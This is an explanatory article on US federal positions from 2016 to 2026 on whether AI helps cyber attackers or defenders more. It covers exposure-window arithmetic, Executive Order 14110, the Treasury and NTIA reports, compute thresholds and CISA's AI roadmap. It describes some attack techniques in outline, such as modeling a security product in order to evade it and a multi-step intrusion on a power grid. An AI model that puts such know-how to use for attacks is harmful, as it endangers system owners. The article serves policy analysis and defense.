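# United States federal positions on whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders, 2016 to 2026

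## What the offense-defense balance is and how federal documents speak about it

In cybersecurity, the offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack computer systems compared with defending them. A new technology shifts the balance when it helps one side more than the other. Artificial intelligence helps both. A program that can find dangerous mistakes in a million lines of code is as useful to an attacker as to the company that wrote the code. Since October 2016, officials in the Obama, Biden and both Trump administrations have taken positions on which side gains more, and how soon. Those positions appear in White House reports, executive orders, national strategies, agency plans and research programs.

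Understanding the federal positions requires some idea of how an attack on software proceeds. AI can speed up several steps of an attack, and the offense-defense balance depends a good deal on which ones it speeds up.

### From flaw to patch

Most software contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider do things the maker never intended, such as reading another user's files or running commands on the machine. An attacker who knows about a vulnerability still has to develop an exploit, which is code or a method that uses the flaw, and then reach a machine where the flaw hasn't been fixed.

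Defenders work at the same time as attackers. Someone finds the flaw, the software's maker writes and releases a patch (a change to the software that removes the flaw), and each owner then has to install it, because a patch protects only the systems it is installed on. A flaw that has no patch, because the maker doesn't yet know about it or hasn't yet fixed it, is called a zero-day, and owners can do little about it except shield the software or switch it off.

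Releasing a patch helps attackers find the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what the maker changed. The release therefore starts a race between attackers, who work backwards from the patch to an exploit, and owners, who still have to install the patch. The exposure window is the time between when attackers can exploit a flaw and when the owner installs the patch. If both are counted in days from the patch's release, the window is the installation day minus the exploit day, or zero if the result is negative.

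The numbers in this table are invented, to illustrate the arithmetic:

| Illustrative case | Attackers have an exploit | Owners install the patch | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | day 40 | day 30 | none |
| AI speeds up exploit writing | day 2 | day 30 | 28 days |
| AI speeds up installation as well | day 2 | day 5 | 3 days |
| Attackers use AI to find the flaw 10 days before the patch comes out | day −10 | day 30 | 40 days |
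| The same, with fast installation | day −10 | day 5 | 15 days |
| The maker uses AI to remove the flaw before selling the software | never | not needed | none |

Speed matters here only relative to the other side's speed. If AI had cut the attackers' time from 400 days to 40, owners would have been unaffected, because everyone had patched by day 30. Cutting it from 40 days to 2 lets attackers strike before owners have patched. Faster installation removes most of that added exposure, but it can't help during the ten days before the patch exists. Reducing the risk in that period requires the maker to find the flaw sooner, ideally before the software goes on sale.

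Real owners patch more slowly than the hypothetical ones. The telecommunications company Verizon found that organizations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The roughly 13,000 organizations in its data had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that the federal government lists as already in use by attackers, down from 38 percent.

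Attackers, for their part, often don't wait for a patch at all. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, drew on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and put the mean time to exploit a flaw at about minus seven days, which is to say a week before the patch. The average in 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. (One can't subtract the Mandiant figure from the Verizon one as in the table, since they come from different samples.)

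AI does not seem to have been the main cause of this through the end of 2025. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and systemic failures. Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw finding, so the window was already wide before then.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) puts similar reasoning into a mathematical model that links the lifetime of each flaw with the growth of attackers' activity. In one version, the system can withstand the attack only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they patch them. With a fixed budget, defenders do best by balancing discovery and patching. In a numerical example, AI accelerates both attack and defense, patching gets faster, discovery becomes the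 bottleneck, and the expected number of exploits goes from finite to unbounded. Defenders who put everything into faster patching could still lose ground. The model's rates are assumed, and near the boundary between finite and unbounded exploits, small changes in those rates produce large changes in the result, so the model supports a warning about bottlenecks better than a forecast.

### Why the two sides differ

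Even when both sides work equally fast, an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw on one machine that matters, while a defender must find and fix flaws and install the patches everywhere, which in a hospital may mean interrupting equipment in use. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists further asymmetries from earlier work arguing that AI favors attackers for now. Repair costs more than attack and takes longer to deploy. Attackers can also tolerate a high failure rate and rerun an unreliable AI tool, while defenders have to put reliability first.

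The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, but also that an intrusion usually takes several further actions, each of which gives the defender a chance to detect it.

*Cybersecurity AI* also reports a test in which AI agents attacked and defended systems in live capture-the-flag contests, where the scoring rewards keeping services running. When a defense counted as successful only if it kept the service available, there was no statistically significant difference between the defenders' success rate and the attackers' rate of getting in. This is only weak evidence against the idea that offense must always win, because both sides in such a contest work under the same constraints and no contestant has to patch thousands of machines across many offices.

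Specialists remain divided. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collects nine arguments from the literature that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense. Lohn also suggests that the effects of AI may appear early in cyber conflict because the work is entirely digital, which lets developers quickly and repeatedly train an AI system and test it on the real task.

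The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI will favor attackers or defenders, and says the outcome depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. For example, defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI security tools because there is no standard method for checking their quality, while attackers do not share that hesitation. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, similarly says that the net advantage "is not predetermined", varies from tool to tool, and responds to decisions about research and deployment. If that is right, a government statement about the balance is partly a prediction and partly an attempt to shift the balance.

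### What a federal document can do

A federal document's force depends on its type. An executive order is the strongest instrument a president can issue alone. It must rest on a power that the Constitution or Congress gives the president, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains, and it can direct agencies to act and set them deadlines. It has the force of law until Congress, a court or a president undoes it. Presidents often undo earlier orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of a rule that federal contractors tell their workers they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it, Clinton reversed it, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order, and Obama revoked his. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI order of October 2023, on the first day of his second term.

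A national strategy does not have that force. It states an administration's priorities, which agencies then pursue with the powers and budgets they already have. An agency roadmap is one agency's plan for its own work, and its next director can rewrite it. A research program isn't binding either. The government pays teams or offers prizes, and gets a tool or a measurement in return. But a research program can show whether a machine is able to find and fix flaws, which an order can't do.

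A binding operational directive is, by law, a compulsory direction to federal agencies for safeguarding federal information and systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security has the authority to develop it, according to CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 23-01*. CISA, the department's cyber defense agency, manages these directives in practice. They apply only to certain civilian agencies. They do not cover "national security systems" or certain military and intelligence systems, according to CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives*, and they give CISA no power over a private bank or power company.

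Five bodies recur in what follows:

- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defends civilian federal networks and helps the owners of critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, banking and hospitals whose failure would harm the country.
- NSA, the National Security Agency, collects foreign intelligence by cyber means and also protects national security systems, so it has an interest in both halves of the balance.
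- DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, pays for high-risk research on behalf of the Department of Defense (since September 2025 the Department of War).
- ONCD, the Office of the National Cyber Director, coordinates cyber policy from the White House.
- The Treasury Department leads the federal government's work with banks and other financial firms on their security.

Documents this different are hard to compare by tone. Four questions make it easier:

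1. Whom, according to the text, does AI help?
2. When?
3. On what condition?
4. What does the government order or pay for?

The first three together give the document's stance, which is what it states or assumes about which side AI helps. The fourth is a check on the others. Writing in a strategy that AI will favor defenders places no burden on anyone, but an order to patch within days takes staff time and interrupts services, so officials presumably issue one only if they believe the threat is real.

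The June 2026 announcement of Binding Operational Directive 26-04 illustrates these questions. In it, CISA (2026) warned that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" between a patch's release and its exploitation, which closely matches the second row of the table above. According to this warning, AI may soon help attackers to the extent that owners install patches slowly.

The directive follows from this stance. Agencies must rank flaws by whether the affected system faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. They must fix the worst flaws quickly and may put off the rest. The shortest deadline is three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. In some cases agencies also have to check whether an intruder got in before they patched the flaw, which makes sense only if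 even faster patching will sometimes come too late. The directive doesn't cover contractors, but CISA told agencies to review the contracts of those that support or run agency systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

### The Obama White House, October 2016

The earliest statements are less definite. The first takes up about a page in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a general survey of AI policy. The White House uses the council to coordinate science policy across the agencies, and the subcommittee that wrote the survey included the NSA, the CIA and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

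The page has essentially one sentence on offense, in which the council expected AI to play an increasing role in "both defensive (reactive) measures and offensive (proactive) measures". The council did not say who would take the offensive measures. The word "proactive" suggests that it may have had American operators in mind at least as much as foreign intruders, but this is not clear from the text.

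Almost everything else on the page concerns defense. The council argued that designing and running secure systems takes a lot of experts' time, and that automating some or all of that work could bring strong security to many more systems "at dramatically lower cost" and help defenders respond faster. For the longer term, it imagined AI that would sift huge, changing and incomplete data about a network, anticipate attacks, find vulnerabilities and act before anyone exploited them. As evidence, it cited DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held ten weeks earlier among programs that found and patched flaws on their own.

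The economic argument applies equally to attackers. Writing an exploit is also expert work, so a machine that does it cheaply lets many more people attack, just as automating defensive work lets many more people defend. In the table's terms, the council described AI speeding up the defenders' clock but not the attackers'.

The date probably explains some of this. The passage concerns "Narrow AI", systems built for one task. In the covering letter, the White House science adviser John Holdren and chief technology officer Megan Smith wrote that machines were very unlikely to match broad human intelligence within twenty years. Officials who expected only specialized tools had less reason to imagine a general-purpose model that any customer might use for hacking.

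In 2016 the council held that AI helps both attackers and defenders, with the emphasis on defense. It saw this happening to some degree already and expected more in future. It attached almost no conditions, beyond noting that AI systems themselves need protection. It gave no orders, but Recommendation 22 asked agencies to account in their plans for how AI and cybersecurity affect each other, and asked the people working in the two fields to consult each other. The recommendation set no deadline or budget.

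### The 2019 workshop and its two reports

Under the first Trump administration, two subcommittees of the same council held a workshop on the question at the University of Maryland on June 4–6, 2019. The participants were officials, academics and company researchers, including people from the NSA, DARPA, the Department of Homeland Security and Google's AI research group. Small groups drafted sections at the workshop, which became a short text in March 2020 and a detailed one that NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, dates to June 2.

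The short version, NITRD's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2020), is the first of these documents to refer to a balance. It states that AI techniques "could change the current asymmetric defender-versus-adversary balance". "Asymmetric" implies that one side already had an advantage. The sentence doesn't specify which side the change would favor, but the ones after it describe only gains for defenders: systems that react at the speed of the network, and software that analyzes code and writes defensive patches in seconds instead of days or weeks. Defenders could, "in principle", stop attacks as they occur.

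The body of the work is less optimistic than its opening summary. Both texts appear in full in Vanderbilt University's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Workshop* (2020), the closing report on an Army grant that paid for participants' travel. In the June text, the participants call AI an important opportunity to alter the asymmetries between attacker and defender. A page later, they write that attackers will probably use AI too, that this could dramatically alter the risks and costs of attack, and that research must first establish how AI changes the balance.

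The participants' account of AI-run attacks is also far more specific than the single sentence of 2016. They distinguished attacks by how much the attacker knows about the network. The attacking program can plan its steps in advance against a stable, familiar network, but has to plan with probabilities against an uncertain one. When it has almost no information, it explores the network and learns as it goes, while trying to stay hidden and avoid decoys. In one technique they described, the attacker's program generates many samples of code, predicts whether the victim's security product will flag each one, and uses the answers to build a model of the product, which shows the attacker how to get past it. As countermeasures, the participants proposed confining each piece of software to the behavior it normally needs, and changing defenses often enough that what an attacker has learned becomes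 outdated.

For defense, the participants worked through an attack on a power grid. An employee opens a fraudulent email, which gives the attacker a foothold on an ordinary workstation. Malware records keystrokes and fills the disk so that the machine needs repair. When a system administrator logs in to repair it, the attacker captures the administrator's password, moves to the grid operator's console and can shut down the whole distribution network. Defenders would typically detect any one of these events, but they lack a system that recognizes them as steps in a single plan while there is still time to intervene. The participants wanted AI to fill this gap, a research proposal based on the argument that an attack with many steps gives defenders many chances to detect it.

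The participants also recognized that an automated defense may cut off machines that people need. Locking down suspicious activity "just in case" is a nuisance in an office, but on an electrical grid it could be too disruptive or dangerous. Keeping a human in the loop guards against that but slows the defender down, and the participants did not resolve this trade-off.

The 2020 texts describe AI as helping both attackers and defenders, and say the opportunity for defenders depends on research and safe deployment. They give no date, and they call for "substantial research investment" without specifying a sum or a program to fund. They treat any task list as outside the workshop's scope. NITRD said the subcommittees might later develop joint recommendations for federal research.

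## Executive Order 14110: the cyber provisions of October 2023

The texts of 2016 and 2020 called for planning and research but set no deadlines. President Biden set deadlines for most of what he asked for in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. The order covers subjects from visas to civil rights, and its main cyber provisions are in section 4 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Biden didn't predict in the order whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, so his expectations have to be inferred from what he told departments and companies to do.

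### Which models the order covered

Biden's order concerns general-purpose AI models rather than the single-task systems that the officials of 2016 had in mind. To count as what the order calls a "dual-use foundation model", a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data instead of relying on human labels). It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and be applicable in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

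The order gives three examples of such tasks. Two are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and evading human control by deception. The cyber example is enabling powerful attacks against many different targets through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". This excludes a model that only writes convincing fraudulent emails and a tool that breaks into only one product. But the definition still covers a model whose safeguards make it refuse to help hackers, because the order counts the underlying ability, including any that a user could easily bring out.

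### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from the companies developing these models. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand records from industry for the national defense. Companies had to describe their training runs, state who held each model's weights (essentially its parameters), and explain how they protected both. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

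The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for such tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits".

Biden's order used computing power to identify the training runs that mattered, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 would therefore take roughly 10,000 such chips running for a year. A separate duty covered the owners of computing clusters able to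 perform 10^20 operations a second. Running at that theoretical maximum, a cluster would reach the model threshold in 10^6 seconds, or just under twelve days.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. The rule it proposed that September, in the Federal Register (2024), would have required quarterly reporting. Companies would have emailed BIS about any training run above the threshold that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer questions about it.

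Because the Defense Production Act concerns national defense, BIS had to explain how AI models related to it, and it cited uses for both defenders and attackers. It said that makers of security software use AI to detect attacks and respond to them faster, so the defense industry would need the models. It also said that adversaries might use the models against the United States, so the government had to know which dangerous abilities developers had found in them, including the ability to find software flaws and write exploits.

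### Foreign customers of American cloud services

Section 4.2(c) addresses attackers abroad who rent American computers. It relies on a different legal authority, the national emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in April 2015. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", and to identify the customer and the training run. Providers would also have to cut off any foreign reseller that didn't supply the same information about its own customers. Under section 4.2(d), resellers would have to verify who those customers were and keep their names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses.

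A cloud provider can't easily tell what a customer's model will be able to do, so the order's interim test was again based on computing power rather than hacking ability. A model counted as potentially useful for hacking if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. Commerce published a proposed rule, and Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, commented on it that April.

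In Section 4.7, Biden also directed the council of federal chief data officers to write guidelines for security reviews of the government's own data, covering data whose release could help someone develop "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities".

### Infrastructure, and AI as a defender

Section 4.3(a) addresses a different danger, that defenders' own use of AI makes them easier to attack. Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had to assess each year how deploying AI in their sectors might expose systems to failures, physical attacks and cyber attacks. They worked with CISA on cross-sector risks and sent the results to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary then had to incorporate NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk into the safety guidelines for infrastructure owners. After that, the White House was to coordinate steps toward making suitable parts of the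 guidelines mandatory. Biden could only encourage the independent regulatory agencies to do the same.

With section 4.3(b) the order turns to "AI's potential to improve United States cyber defenses". Biden told the Defense Department, for national security systems, and Homeland Security, for the rest of the government, each to complete a pilot project within 180 days. They were to test and deploy AI, "such as large-language models", to help find and fix vulnerabilities in critical government software, systems and networks. Ninety days later each had to report to the president's national security adviser which flaws the AI had helped to find and fix, and what the department had learned about using it. (CISA ran Homeland Security's pilot.)

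In the same order, Biden required companies to report AI's ability to find vulnerabilities as a hazard and told two departments to use that ability in pilots. The discovery work is the same whether the vulnerability is then exploited, as in the order's definition of a dangerous model ("discovery and exploitation"), or fixed, as in its instructions for the pilots ("discovery and remediation").

| Section | Task | Due | How AI appears |
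|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a) | Commerce requires reports on training runs and test results | January 28, 2024 | mainly a hazard |
| 4.2(c) | Commerce proposes the cloud rule | January 28, 2024 | a hazard |
| 4.3(a)(i) | Agencies assess AI risks in each infrastructure sector | January 28, 2024, then yearly | a weakness in defenders' own systems |
| 4.3(a)(ii) | Treasury reports on AI-specific cyber risks in finance | March 28, 2024 | a hazard to manage |
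| 4.3(b) | Defense and Homeland Security complete their pilots | April 27, 2024 | a tool |
| 4.6 | Commerce reports on open-weight models | July 26, 2024 | both |

The two halves are consistent, but the order did little to connect them. It gave those running the pilots no right to the companies' test results, although a model that was good at finding flaws in a red-team test would have been an obvious choice to try on government software. The pilots also covered only the government's own systems, while private owners of infrastructure received guidelines.

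### Treasury's answer: attackers first

Biden asked Treasury for best practices, and the department also assessed who would benefit first from AI. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) draws on 42 interviews, mostly with financial firms, their trade associations and their technology suppliers. The department thought attackers using advanced AI tools would likely have the advantage "at least initially" as the tools spread, by "outpacing and outnumbering their targets". This is much more direct than anything in the 2016 or 2020 texts, though Treasury didn't estimate how long that advantage might last.

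The prediction has less support than the executive summary suggests. In the body of the report, the department attributed it to "some experts from financial institutions" and cautioned that it was recording participants' perceptions, not making an authoritative assessment of how firms used AI. Many interviewees also believed that most AI-related risks were ordinary software risks, which a firm could manage as it manages its other IT. Most said that successful attacks so far had relied mainly on deceiving people and faking identities.

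The U.S. Department of the Treasury nevertheless described the mechanism behind the exposure window. If AI tools speed up both finding a flaw and writing the exploit, attackers could outpace patching and intrusion detection. Generative AI could also produce slightly altered versions of existing malware, which are more likely to get past security products that look for known signatures. Many participants expected this to matter at first only for less sophisticated malware.

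Many banks had used machine learning against fraud for more than a decade, and some had added tools that flag unusual network behavior. They were cautious about generative AI because they found it costly and very hard to validate for uses where errors are unacceptable. Many began with low-risk uses such as coding assistants. Attackers don't need to meet that standard of validation, which is probably a large part of why the interviewees expected attackers to move first.

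Treasury also found that the advantage depends on the defender's size. Some of the largest banks reported employing hundreds of AI developers, and one large firm estimated that models trained on its own records had cut fraud by half. Small institutions lack the records and staff to do this. Firms also share little fraud data, although they have shared information on cyber threats through an industry center since 1999. Fraud that the large firms block would probably move to the small ones, and several interviewees thought this might eventually push the industry toward consolidation.

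Treasury recommended, but did not require, strengthening risk management, considering more AI in defense, and sharing more threat information. Its position was that AI helps attackers first, but that firms can counter this early advantage if they adapt.

### Open-weight models: monitor, don't restrict

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Section 4.6 called for a report from Commerce on such models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on the work and received 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), assesses these models by marginal risk, the danger that openness adds. A risk counts only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines or smaller models. For decisions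 about restricting future releases, it must also exceed the risk from open models already in circulation.

On offense, NTIA reasoned that a user who holds the weights can remove safeguards more easily than they could trick a closed model. Adapting an existing model to cyber operations also costs far less than training a new one, which would most help attackers who operate often enough to have their own training data. The developer can't see what users do with the model or take it back. NTIA listed phishing, malware and the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws among the possible uses, and warned that the number of attacks might overwhelm law enforcement.

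NTIA then gave several reasons to doubt that openness added much to what attackers could already do. Tools for unskilled attackers have been improving for years, and capable ones, such as the Metasploit attack toolkit, are free online. Hackers whose methods already work may not bother to rebuild them around a new model. NTIA thought attackers' largest near-term gain might be in phishing and other ways of deceiving people.

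Part of the case that open models help defenders is that a hospital or bank can run one on its own machines, without sending sensitive data to another company, and adapt it to its own network. NTIA also argued that if models become good at attack, defenders can use the same skill to find unnoticed flaws and to imitate their adversaries realistically in exercises. It conceded that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally, which limits how much credit open models deserve.

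NTIA declined to say which effect was larger. It found too little evidence to either justify restrictions or rule them out permanently. Restrictions also had drawbacks, including slower research and the likelihood that foreign developers would release comparable weights anyway. NTIA therefore recommended that the government not restrict the release of weights for now, but collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if one was crossed. It acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor and respond to many of these risks.

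NTIA recognized a weakness in this plan, which is that evidence of a model's danger may arrive only after its release, when restriction no longer works. It proposed monitoring closed models, whose abilities tend to appear later in open ones, and measuring the delay, which it called the "policymaking runway".

According to UK AI Security Institute figures in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), leading open-weight models perform on cyber tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In evaluations between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports a lag of about eight months across twelve security benchmarks. After Biden's order, Commerce took more than ten months to propose its quarterly reporting rule. If officials began drafting a restriction only after a closed model showed a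 dangerous ability, people could probably download an open-weight model with the same ability before the restriction took effect.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Industry objected mainly that the reporting rule burdened developers and measured the wrong thing. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) called computing power a poor measure of risk, since a heavily trained model may be harmless while a cheaper, better one is dangerous. The center, part of a Washington think tank, wanted thresholds based on performance. It noted that the AI Safety Institute, also in Commerce, was already drafting guidelines for assessing models by their capabilities. It also worried that in open-source projects it may be unclear who "owns" a model's weights. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, complained of "significant operational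 burdens", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports instead of quarterly ones.

BIS estimated in its Federal Register notice that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Spread over 15 companies, that looks like a modest burden of about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. BIS also acknowledged that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the reporting duty covered almost nothing a hacker could use at the time. The number of models covered would have grown, however. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will have passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028.

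The complaint about measurement is harder to dismiss. NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has too few parameters to meet the order's definition, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason longer or try many times, and the training threshold doesn't count the computing this uses. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that an older model may be unable to make good use of vastly more computing.

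*HoF-Bench* (2026) describes a small trial with open-weight models that use only three to five billion parameters at a time. Once someone had isolated the relevant code, these models reproduced much of the published analysis of several flaws that frontier models had made famous. Isolating the code is a good part of the work, so the trial doesn't show that small models equal large ones. The ranking of the models also changed from one task to the next, which makes it hard to represent hacking skill with a single number.

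Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy but defend it as a first filter. Developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold spares small firms. They argue that a threshold should determine which models get a closer look, and that capability tests should then determine what to do about them. They thought the order mostly worked this way, since crossing 10^26 operations triggered notification and the sharing of test results but did not block a model's release. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that such thresholds may be the only workable option until agencies can evaluate models well themselves, and that a mistaken threshold means extra paperwork for some companies.

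This reply works for the reporting duty, because the information the government requested included test results on finding flaws and writing exploits. It is weaker for the cloud rule, because the interim threshold itself determined which models had hacking potential, and the minimum report under the order contained only the customer's identity and the fact of the training run.

### The rescission and what outlived it

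President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, after less than fifteen months in force (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The reporting duty ended with it. Quarterly reporting had apparently never begun, since a mid-November 2024 copy of *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal.

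The finished reports lasted better because they had never depended on legal force. Treasury's advice to banks remained available, as did the fact sheet announcing NTIA's recommendation against restricting open weights (NTIA, 2024). The monitoring NTIA wanted also continued in some form. In July 2026 the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the model was ahead of earlier open models at writing exploits but well behind the best closed ones.

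The order's disputed compute threshold survived in state law. California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations and carries penalties of up to $1 million, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). At the federal level, the Congressional Research Service sees similarities between some tasks in Biden's order and those in Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Trump's order includes a voluntary access scheme that selects models by a classified test of their cyber ability.

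## CISA's Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence and its test of AI tools

Much of Homeland Security's cyber work under Biden's order fell to CISA. On November 14, 2023, two weeks after the signing, CISA (2023) published a plan for its own AI work through 2024, combining tasks from the order with others the agency had chosen. In the press release, *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), CISA Director Jen Easterly said that AI "holds immense promise in enhancing our nation's cybersecurity" and that it "also presents enormous risks". Her statement doesn't make clear whether the promise or the risk is greater, and the roadmap doesn't settle the question either.

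### What CISA planned to do

CISA's vision statement described a future in which AI advances the nation's cyber defense, critical infrastructure is protected from malicious uses of AI, and AI developers treat the security of their products "as a core business requirement". The roadmap's three aims were similar to this vision. CISA would promote the use of AI for cybersecurity, protect AI systems from cyber threats, and deter malicious actors from using AI against critical infrastructure. It divided the work into five "lines of effort" with 24 objectives in total.

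| Line of effort | Objectives | Examples of tasks | Proposed measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use AI responsibly in CISA's own work | 6 | List the agency's uses of AI, build a testbed, try AI for finding vulnerabilities in government systems, limit bias | More responsible uses of AI tools across the agency |
| 2. Assure AI systems | 6 | Assess the risks of AI in infrastructure, advise on buying and building secure AI | Closer adherence to CISA's guidance |
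| 3. Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI | 3 | Work with AI developers, share information on AI-driven threats, publish on new risks | Number of publications and engagements |
| 4. Work with other agencies, foreign partners and the public | 5 | Attend interagency meetings, write joint guidance | Share of AI guidance and policy documents written with those partners |
| 5. Build AI expertise | 4 | Recruit specialists, train staff in the technology and its law and ethics | More AI expertise in the workforce |

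("Assure" roughly means giving good grounds for trusting a system. The roadmap has two definitions of assurance, because AI researchers and security specialists had used the word separately since at least the 1980s.)

CISA called these measures "notional" and promised more specific ones in its annual operating plans. It admitted that measuring effectiveness, as opposed to performance, was difficult. None of the five measures would show whether attackers or defenders were gaining from AI. A count of publications shows only how often CISA has warned people. The first measure counts a new AI tool as progress even if it catches nothing that the old tools missed. CISA did list a more relevant outcome, that its network defenders use AI to stop threats "before damaging intrusions occur", but it set no measure for that outcome.

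### Which side the roadmap favors

CISA assumed that both attackers and defenders would use AI. It wrote that AI tools could help defend against traditional threats and "emerging AI-driven threats", but it did not estimate how much AI would help either side, or when. Treasury went further in its report four months later, warning that attackers would probably have the advantage at first.

Six of the roadmap's objectives concern CISA's own use of AI, six concern the security of AI systems, and only three concern attackers' use of AI. The first of these three created JCDC.AI, a group within the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA plans defenses with companies. The group was to work on threats and vulnerabilities "affecting AI systems". This mostly means attacks on AI, which can be carried out without using AI. The other two objectives address attackers who use AI, but their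 tasks are to share information, publish materials and choose a way of assessing the risk, which seem unlikely to deter anyone.

I think the count is weak evidence of whether CISA's officials believe AI favors attackers or defenders, since an agency whose job is defense will write a mostly defensive list of tasks either way.

CISA came closer to taking a side in a set of questions and answers about the roadmap, where it wrote that AI would make it easier for adversaries to "inflict harms that today we can only imagine", and that the risks would grow as AI systems became more capable and easier for bad actors to obtain. Its examples of how AI could help defenders were more modest: reading threat reports, automating incident reporting and translating code into memory-safe languages.

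Memory-safe languages prevent most errors in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use, a common source of serious vulnerabilities. If AI could reliably translate old code into these languages, software makers could remove most of these flaws before attackers found them. CISA presented this as a possibility but gave no evidence that the tools of the time could do it.

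### AI as software

The roadmap's main argument about responsibility starts from the premise that AI systems are software. CISA said that technology companies had for four decades put features and speed to market ahead of security, leaving customers to deal with the resulting flaws. AI companies could repeat this. CISA therefore wanted them to make their products secure by design, meaning that the maker builds security in from the start instead of leaving it to the user. It also wanted them to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open and accountable about it, and make it a top business priority.

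A practical reason to put the burden on manufacturers is that a flaw removed before release never needs a patch. But CISA had no power to impose this on AI companies. It wrote in the roadmap that manufacturers "must follow" secure by design principles, but in the questions and answers it wrote that they "are encouraged to follow" them, which more accurately describes its authority.

CISA acknowledged that AI software might differ from traditional software but held that fundamental security practices still apply. Those practices plainly apply to the servers and ordinary code around a model, but they fit less well when an attacker manipulates the training data, because the resulting weakness lies in the model's parameters and a developer may have no faulty line of code to correct. CISA planned to test how well existing procedures handle AI flaws by running an AI vulnerability through the process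 researchers use to report flaws to makers, and by adding AI flaws to the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalog.

A second limit, which matters more for the offense-defense balance, is that applying secure by design to AI products protects only those products from attack. A model that is very hard to break into can still write exploits for a customer who asks. The principle helps against that customer only if the makers of all other software follow it too, leaving fewer flaws for the model to find.

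### The pilot of 2023 and 2024

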